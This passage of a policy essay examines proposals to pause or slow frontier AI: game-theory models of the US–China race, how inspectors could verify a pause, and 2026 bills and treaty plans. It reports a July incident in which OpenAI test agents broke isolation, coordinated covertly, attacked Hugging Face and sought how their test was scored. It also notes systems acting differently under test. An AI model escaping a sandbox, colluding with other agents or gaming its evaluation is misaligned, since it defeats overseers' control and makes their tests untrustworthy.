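Most of these doubts concern rivalry between the United States and China. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

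### The race as a game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between two states to work out when a pause is in a state's own interest. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C.

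In the model, racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A state that pauses may still win later, and the model assumes its system is perfectly safe.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W = 1. With a low setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time. The model's formulas then give one state these average payoffs:

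| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. At C = 5, each state does better by matching its rival's choice, so the outcome depends on trust. At C = 10, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does. The incentives shift from the first pattern to the second at C = 1.6, and from the second to the third at C = 8.9.

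Neither number is high if losing control would kill a country's whole population, so a self-interested state need not always race. A smaller gap between the winner's and loser's benefits also makes pausing easier to sustain. If the loser kept 30 percent of the winner's benefit, a mutual pause would become stable at C = 0.8.

The result depends heavily on the 15 percent. Suppose a government thinks racing carries only a 1 percent risk but would still raise its chance of winning to 82 percent. It would keep to a mutual pause only if C were above 38. Two governments that dread extinction equally could therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about how likely it is.

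Another problem arises when one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader then does best to pause, while its rival does best to race.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. But a government can fund an institute and still be unwilling to give up a lead, and the United States rejected a pause at the Security Council in September 2026. The model also leaves out domestic politics, additional countries, and the possibility that the loser builds its own superintelligence later.

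### How long a leader can pause alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that stops while a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower learns partly from its own research and partly from the leader's. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, so it slows down and needs more than six months to catch up.

Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate. That requires the follower to get about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and one with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

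In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, and 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months, with more safety research. Both figures assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone from the other country's. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Pausing unilaterally is therefore a good plan only for a country that expects its finished AI to protect the world.

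### Why the timing matters

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, covers the period from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project judges that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

A model can cause a catastrophe in any month that it exists, and each step to a more capable model adds a separate risk. Gan sums these risks into a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to H = 1.386.

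If safety researchers learn nothing during a 12-month pause at the start, the pause adds 0.028 to H because the world spends an extra year with the first and least dangerous model. The same pause later lowers H by 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 70 percent.

This saving comes from a compute overhang. Companies keep adding chips during the pause, so they resume with four times as much compute, and research initially goes twice as fast. The remaining work takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the world spends less time with each of the dangerous later models. If the pause starts later, the world spends it with a more dangerous model, and a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the overall risk.

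People usually worry about an overhang for the opposite reason, that a sudden jump would leave no time to notice and correct problems. Gan assumes that a given step is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a month. If a step instead became twice as dangerous when it happened twice as fast, catching up would add about 0.29 to H, and the early pause would raise the chance of catastrophe to 78 percent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

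A pause is much more valuable if safety researchers use it well. In one version of the scenario, companies pause for a year at the start, use their idle research compute for safety, and then resume at the original pace, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

Starting later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is around month nine. Even then, waiting improves the result only from 30 to 27 percent.

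Bostrom prefers a late pause, when researchers can study the finished system. In his model, the danger comes when developers launch the system, while in Gan's, a powerful AI system is dangerous for as long as it exists. So the best timing depends largely on whether developers can study a finished system safely. Gan's results also have little bearing on a pause that starts today, because the scenario begins in the month an automated coder arrives.

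### What inspectors could see

If two countries pause together, each will want to check on the other. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a data centre can be before it looks like any other building. They measure size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip:

- A site with 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that are unusual for a building of its size. Satellites can find it reliably.
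- A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.
- A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

That is enough to exceed the limits that campaigners have proposed. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, a thousand chips would reach 10^24 calculations in a month. That is the lowest limit on a training run among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A hundred thousand chips would reach the highest, 10^27, in less than ten months.

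New chips are easier to control than those companies have already bought. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory, and governments could halt production if necessary. Of the about 20 million leading AI chips that already exist, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for.

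Supporters of an agreement are more optimistic. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project has called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise its case, verification is feasible because about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

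The remaining 1 percent would still be about 200,000 chips. The argument also works better for a slowdown than for a pause, because a secret project can more easily overtake open projects that have stopped than ones that are still advancing.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that they could visit data centres now, but that visits take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, which would give both sides evidence without requiring them to trust the same processors.

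Research is the hardest thing to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new algorithms in two well-known models. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

Governments would have to watch people instead, for example by rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing researchers and stationing auditors inside companies. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people may have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide.

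### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to detect cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a trailing country that secretly resumes work at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it complies for a year first, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, because it has more chips by then. Inspectors therefore have less than half as long to discover a secret project that starts after two years, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

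Gan chooses some payoffs to show how much inspection would be enough. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other finds out in time and the race resumes. If the chance of getting caught is q, cheating pays on average

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2

This is less than 2.5 when q is above 32 percent. As the time shrinks, maintaining a 32 percent chance requires more intensive inspection, and neither country will pay more for inspection than it gains from the agreement. In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends that period to about 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. An agreement is also impossible at the original cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader.

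The payoffs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts. The general pattern is more convincing, but it depends on countries adding chips during the pause. An agreement that also stopped chip production would remove the main reason the time shrinks.

If the chance of getting caught is 32 percent, a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. Lowering that success rate to 10 percent would take more than three times as much inspection as either country would pay for in Gan's example. Someone who thinks a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone would want the stricter standard.

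Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier. Roussel and colleagues show that states have more reason to pause when they fear catastrophe more. But inspection deters cheating only if the country that discovers the cheating would resume the race. If racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader may prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, and the follower can predict this. In Gan's scenario, the threat to resume racing becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement is then workable for only about four months.

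### Chips, licences and treaties

Governments could slow AI by controlling chips, licensing developers or signing a treaty. These approaches differ in what they can detect and who has to agree.

| Approach | What it can detect | What it can miss | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | New chips and large data centres | Hidden older chips, small sites and new algorithms | The few countries that make chips or chip-making machines, plus any country that admits inspectors |
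| Licensing | Training and releases that companies declare | Secret work and projects abroad | One country's legislature |
| Treaty | Declared work in all member countries, and suspected sites if inspectors may enter | Small sites, some research and non-members | The United States and China at least |

Licensing is the easiest option to start, but how well it works depends on the licensing agency's power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an American framework under which a federal agency, CAISI, would have to evaluate advanced models before release. The agency couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if the evaluation missed its deadline.

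Chip controls could extend licensing to other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. This would put pressure on countries that buy their chips, but much less on a country that can make its own.

A treaty could have the broadest scope of any slowdown measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes one that combines limits on training, chip tracking and a ban on dangerous research. A treaty would also need the most consent, including from the two countries with the most to lose by stopping.

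### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. Most involve displacement, political backlash, enforcement, or the risk that a pause becomes permanent.

Displacement means the work moves instead of stopping. It might go to less careful companies or countries, into secret projects, or into the armed forces if the pause exempts national security. In Gan's scenario, a limit on monthly risk in the leading country lowers the danger from that country's AI alone from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the worldwide danger from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader most near the end, so the follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous.

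The best reply is to allow no military exemption and to control chips, which a company still needs if it moves abroad. Bostrom accepts that a well-verified international ban might avoid militarisation. Even a rule in one country can help if it spreads the delay more evenly. If the leader uses 5 percent of its compute to make AI more capable and 25 percent for safety, the worldwide danger in Gan's scenario falls to 41 percent. Like the 97 percent, this figure is based on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

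Pausing too early could cause a political backlash, because the pause might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to whoever gave the warnings. A campaign for a pause might also lead some supporters to violence, unite AI companies against safety researchers, or convince governments that AI is too valuable to let a rival have it first.

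The 2023 pause letter is some evidence against the worry about lost credibility. The leading laboratories ignored it and no catastrophe followed, but support for slowing down still grew. By 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for the means to pace AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments build up their ability to regulate now but wait to use it until the need is clear, so that they don't act too early. That would save public patience for when it matters, but it fails if the danger becomes clear too late to act. Some risk of violence would also remain, because campaigners can condemn it but can't control everyone who hears them.

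Enforcing a slowdown could be dangerous too. Bad rules could add paperwork without making anyone safer. Countries might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and the dispute could lead to war. Bostrom also fears that a system strong enough to enforce a pause could make the world more totalitarian.

Supporters can reply that inspectors would watch data centres, not ordinary people, and that nuclear inspections haven't led to tyranny. Inspections also give a falsely accused country a way to clear its name. This is a good defence of monitoring chips but a weaker defence of monitoring research. Scher's list of possible measures includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, though he says some may turn out to be undesirable. A short pause could do without most of these measures, because algorithms would have less time to improve.

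Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each year, waiting one more year could seem sensible. A long pause might also cause a recession and would leave people exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

An expiry date would help, but if the pause ended all at once, companies could use all the chips they had saved up. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rising limit would make the restart more gradual. People could also keep using existing AI during the pause, which would limit the economic damage.

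These measures assume that voters and officials still want the pause to end. Bostrom thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence unacceptable than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Campaigners who rely on public fear to win a pause may therefore find it hard to end, even after researchers have solved the problems that justified it.

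## What do governments, companies and campaigners propose?

For years, people who wanted to slow AI could cite only forecasts and small experiments. Since July 2026 they have also been able to cite a real accident at OpenAI, which has influenced much of the debate.

### The July break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published its investigation of the incident in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

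OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The release quotes some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective".

The incident supports MIRI's claim that an AI pursuing a goal will treat restrictions as obstacles. But it doesn't show that a more capable system would try to take control, because trying to find out how a test is scored is very different from trying to gain power over people.

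A useful rule would have to cover testing inside the company. The agents broke out during an internal test, so a law that required approval only before release would have applied too late. A shutdown button would have helped only once somebody noticed the problem.

Pressure on politicians grew in September. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed.

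### No new restrictions

The Trump administration had taken its position long before the break-in. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

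The July incident did not change the administration's position. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. At the UN eight days later, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

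The next day at the Security Council, Michael Kratsios rejected a pause. He also offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had already warned that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. In August the administration introduced a security review for advanced models, but companies can choose whether to take part.

This position gives fear very little weight. Trump said he would not "stifle growth of anything that's going to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). One argument for it is that existing law already punishes companies that cause harm. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without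 safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit can make companies more careful after a small accident, but nobody would be left to bring one after human extinction.

The main objection is that winning the race is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. Trump's claim about the American lead also weakens his case for speed, because a country that is far ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety and still finish first. The argument from competition is much stronger if the lead is only a few months, as Bostrom believes.

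### Off switches and safety tests

Several bills in Congress would require a little more. A bipartisan House bill would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democratic co-sponsor, said that if people can't turn off a rogue AI, they might as well go to a South Pacific island and "wait for the apocalypse". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

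An off switch costs little and doesn't slow research, so someone who thinks superintelligence is far away can still support it. But it protects people only if they know a system is misbehaving and the system hasn't copied itself to a computer elsewhere. In July, according to Sanders's office, OpenAI didn't know for almost two weeks that a system was misbehaving.

Testing AI systems could reveal problems earlier. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a federal evaluation programme. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess whether systems could match or exceed human thinking in most domains, work alone for long periods, and modify themselves to escape control.

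A separate discussion draft would bring in outside evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

A system may behave differently when it recognises a test, which weakens any testing rule. Testing can also be dangerous, since the July agents escaped from an evaluation. These are reasons to secure the tests better and not to rely on a single pass, but leaving a system untested would not make it safer.

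### Common standards and a slower pace

Amodei and Altman both asked for international rules when they spoke to the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control. Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate reports of accidents, and secure channels for sharing them.

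Neither Altman nor Amodei wanted to stop developing AI. Altman said that it could bring either a new renaissance or an upheaval like the industrial revolution. Amodei promised to "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, which leaves Anthropic to decide how much is necessary.

Many governments were sympathetic. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the companies that the world couldn't leave safety to them. He promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Two days before the council met, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control.

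The G20 makes decisions by consensus and can't force its members to carry them out. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, is a member, so Britain will probably get either an agreement vague enough for the United States to accept or one it doesn't join. A vague standard could still help if it required companies to report accidents, because other developers could then check for the same fault.

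Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, after the company circulated it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

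The requirement to prove imminent danger is the more serious problem. It protects useful models from officials who act on vague fears, but it puts the burden of proof on the government, which has less information. If researchers disagree about whether a model is dangerous, as they do now, the government would probably lose.

Overriding state laws also matters because some states have moved faster than Congress. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his own plan to regulate AI, according to Fortune.

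### Do the companies mean what they say?

Critics accuse the companies of competing in the race they warn about. On 3 September OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Less than two weeks later, its chief executive agreed that companies should slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each released another model within about a week of the calls for a slowdown.

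Sanders's office also points to older promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments. The office says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them. The promises were conditional, so a new release doesn't automatically break one. But each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and stands to lose a lot of money if it has to pause or delay.

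The companies have a reasonable defence. An AI company might believe that everyone should slow down, but that slowing down alone would achieve little. Similarly, a fishing crew may want a catch limit for everyone but fish as hard as it can until there is one, because stopping alone would ruin the crew and save few fish.

Altman gave up part of this defence at the Security Council when he denied that a race prevented OpenAI from slowing down. He said the company had slowed down before and would do so again. OpenAI therefore has less excuse for its pace, unless he is wrong about the race, in which case his promise to slow down is unreliable.

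Companies may also talk about danger partly to impress investors or to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford, as Vance suspects. But companies rarely gain by telling governments that their own product might kill everyone, and independent scientists give similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio, who sells no AI models, told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

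A better test is whether a company supports a law that would slow it down against its wishes. Anthropic's draft does poorly on this test because the government would find it so hard to block a model. The companies' behaviour is therefore a good reason not to rely on voluntary pacing. It is weak evidence that the danger is imaginary, since a company can be right about a risk and still contribute to it.

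### Licences and a halt to self-improvement

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, thinks standards aren't enough. The day after the Security Council meeting, its president, Aguirre (2026), called in *Statement* for every country to license advanced systems both before development and before release. He also wanted executives to face criminal liability for significant harm, and countries to close their markets to companies that failed basic safety requirements. He asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement.

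Aguirre argues that people can have controllable AI tools that cure diseases without the race to replace humans. Requiring a licence before development would also cover internal tests like the one in July. Excluding companies from a market could influence developers abroad, but only those that want to sell there.

Representative Greg Casar has taken up the last of these demands. On 6 November, the day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement and thought some Republicans might support it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

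A narrow ban on AI self-improvement would target the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion and leave chatbots and medical AI mostly untouched. But it is hard to decide where self-improvement starts. A programmer who asks an AI to fix a bug in training code is already using AI to improve AI. Banning all such help would stop much of the industry's ordinary work. If the ban covered only research with no human involvement, developers could easily avoid it by having someone approve each step without reading it.

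Congress could instead limit how much AI speeds up research. But even METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic produced only a rough estimate of the speedup, so a company accused of exceeding the limit could easily dispute the measurement. Legislators would probably do better to restrict specific activities, such as letting agents start large training runs without a person's approval, though this would miss some of what worries them. They would also have to decide whether AI may still do safety research, since much of that work uses the same skills as the research they want to limit.

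### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar want Congress to go much further. Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, becoming the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it on 23 September, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

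The bill has three main parts:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** It covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- **A ban on "precursor characteristics".** These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of them, and a system with even one would be illegal.
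- **A pause on advanced AI.** It would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the details of the pause. At the chip speed used earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about a month. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

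The sponsors' first definition was even broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. The later wording requires a system to do better than people, but still doesn't specify which people or how much better.

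The ban on precursor traits is more important in practice because it could apply immediately. The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying the system's own functions. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research. Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw existing AI.

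Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. The best objection to the bill's text is that a model good enough to speed up medicine would probably be good at AI research too, so the ban could cover it. Read literally, the bill could also affect ordinary users, since it forbids possessing a banned system as well as building one, and some capable models are free to download.

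Supporters could answer that the July agents had already shown some of these traits, so a law that spared every existing model would miss the danger. According to the summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some systems might become legal again after changes. If that is the aim, Congress could say so by setting a level of ability for each trait and a deadline for removing it.

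The end of the pause has a similar problem. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, or end it quickly by approving weak rules. The president would have less control if the pause had an expiry date that Congress could extend.

Even some people who fear superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but "a more measured approach is necessary". He wants an enforceable deal with China. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without such a deal. In Gan's scenario, a country that pauses alone loses its lead in about a year, which supports their concern.

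Sanders had previously tried to slow AI by pausing the construction of data centres. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted a moratorium to give Congress time to write federal rules. A moratorium would be far easier to enforce than a ban on AI with a particular trait, because building sites are easy to see. But it would hold back useful services along with dangerous research, and companies could still use their existing data centres.

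### A ban with conditions

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

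The statement acknowledges that AI tools could bring great health and prosperity, and it calls for restraint only on superintelligence. Its conditions also avoid an objection to the Sanders–Casar ban. Unless Congress changed the law, that ban would remain in force even if researchers solved alignment completely, and people would give up the benefits of superintelligence to avoid a danger that no longer existed.

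The first condition may be impossible to meet. Scientists may want to study a superintelligence before agreeing that one is safe, but the ban would prevent anyone from building it. Supporters can reply that research on weaker systems may be enough, and that if it isn't, this is a reason to keep the ban. Their position is consistent, but someone who expects no consensus should regard the ban as permanent in practice.

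The second condition doesn't specify whose support counts or how much is enough. Most Americans might approve while most people elsewhere object. A company with billions of dollars could also try to win public support through advertising, so the second condition works only together with the first.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose the most restrictive plan. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an international treaty to monitor advanced chips and ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build. Because nobody knows how much compute is safe, they suggest a very low limit, which would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

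They also think that countries must be willing to use force to uphold the treaty. In their view, if a government refused to close an illegal data centre, other countries should be prepared to sabotage or bomb it, even if that government had nuclear weapons. They hope that nobody would have to, because every government would understand the danger of superintelligence and the threat of attack.

The plan follows from MIRI's view that building superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, which would make giving up faster AI progress a small loss by comparison. Yudkowsky has suggested enhancing human intelligence instead, so that smarter people could solve alignment later. The strictest opponents of superintelligence therefore do not necessarily oppose a trans-human future.

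The calculation changes for someone who thinks the danger is much smaller. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, and enforcing the treaty carries a 10 percent chance of a war that kills half of humanity. The treaty would then take as many expected lives among people alive today as it saved, even if it worked perfectly. A smaller chance of war would make the treaty worthwhile again, so the case for it depends on how likely governments are to defy it. It also depends on whether inspectors could find groups of chips that small.

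### What China has said

Britain's standards or a treaty would achieve little without China. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against rival blocs and the "digital hegemony" of powers he did not name, and recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and change. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025.

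At home, Chinese officials have started to emphasise safety more. The national planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

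The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously. But an essay isn't a policy, and a government that is behind in a race has an interest in persuading whoever is ahead to slow down. As with the companies, the test is whether China would accept a rule that restricted its own work, such as one allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres. Its enthusiasm for open-source models is also hard to reconcile with its worries about control, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people around the world have copied it.

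### After the midterms

Congress did very little about AI before the November elections. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By late September the only plausible measure was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

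None of the main proposals had become law by early December:

| Proposal | Main measure | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's S. 2938 | Federal evaluation of advanced AI | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| House kill-switch bill | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Not close to passing when the House left to campaign |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | An off switch for AI | Planned for September 2026, with no date for a vote |
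| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal oversight and outside verification | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Courts could block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised changes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban, pause and new department | Introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Ban on recursive self-improvement | Planned for the new Congress |

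Campaigners are still seeking support for the Sanders–Casar bill. Food & Water Watch, for example, has a petition, *Congress*, urging members to pass it. But unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both houses by wide margins, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale, and the firm expects hearings and subpoenas on AI next year. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing, so Casar and his allies will find it easier to bring proposals forward. Democrats still disagree on what to propose, and some want only tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks.

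The election results are weak evidence that voters want a ban. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that candidates backed by pro-safety groups did well and those backed by the industry did poorly, but that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to the article, strong AI legislation is much more likely than before.

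Trump can still veto any bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override him. A few Republicans already want Congress to act. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI in September, and Hawley and Kennedy have their own proposals. A law on testing or off switches therefore has a better chance than a new department and a permanent ban, though it would do less to stop a company from building superintelligence.
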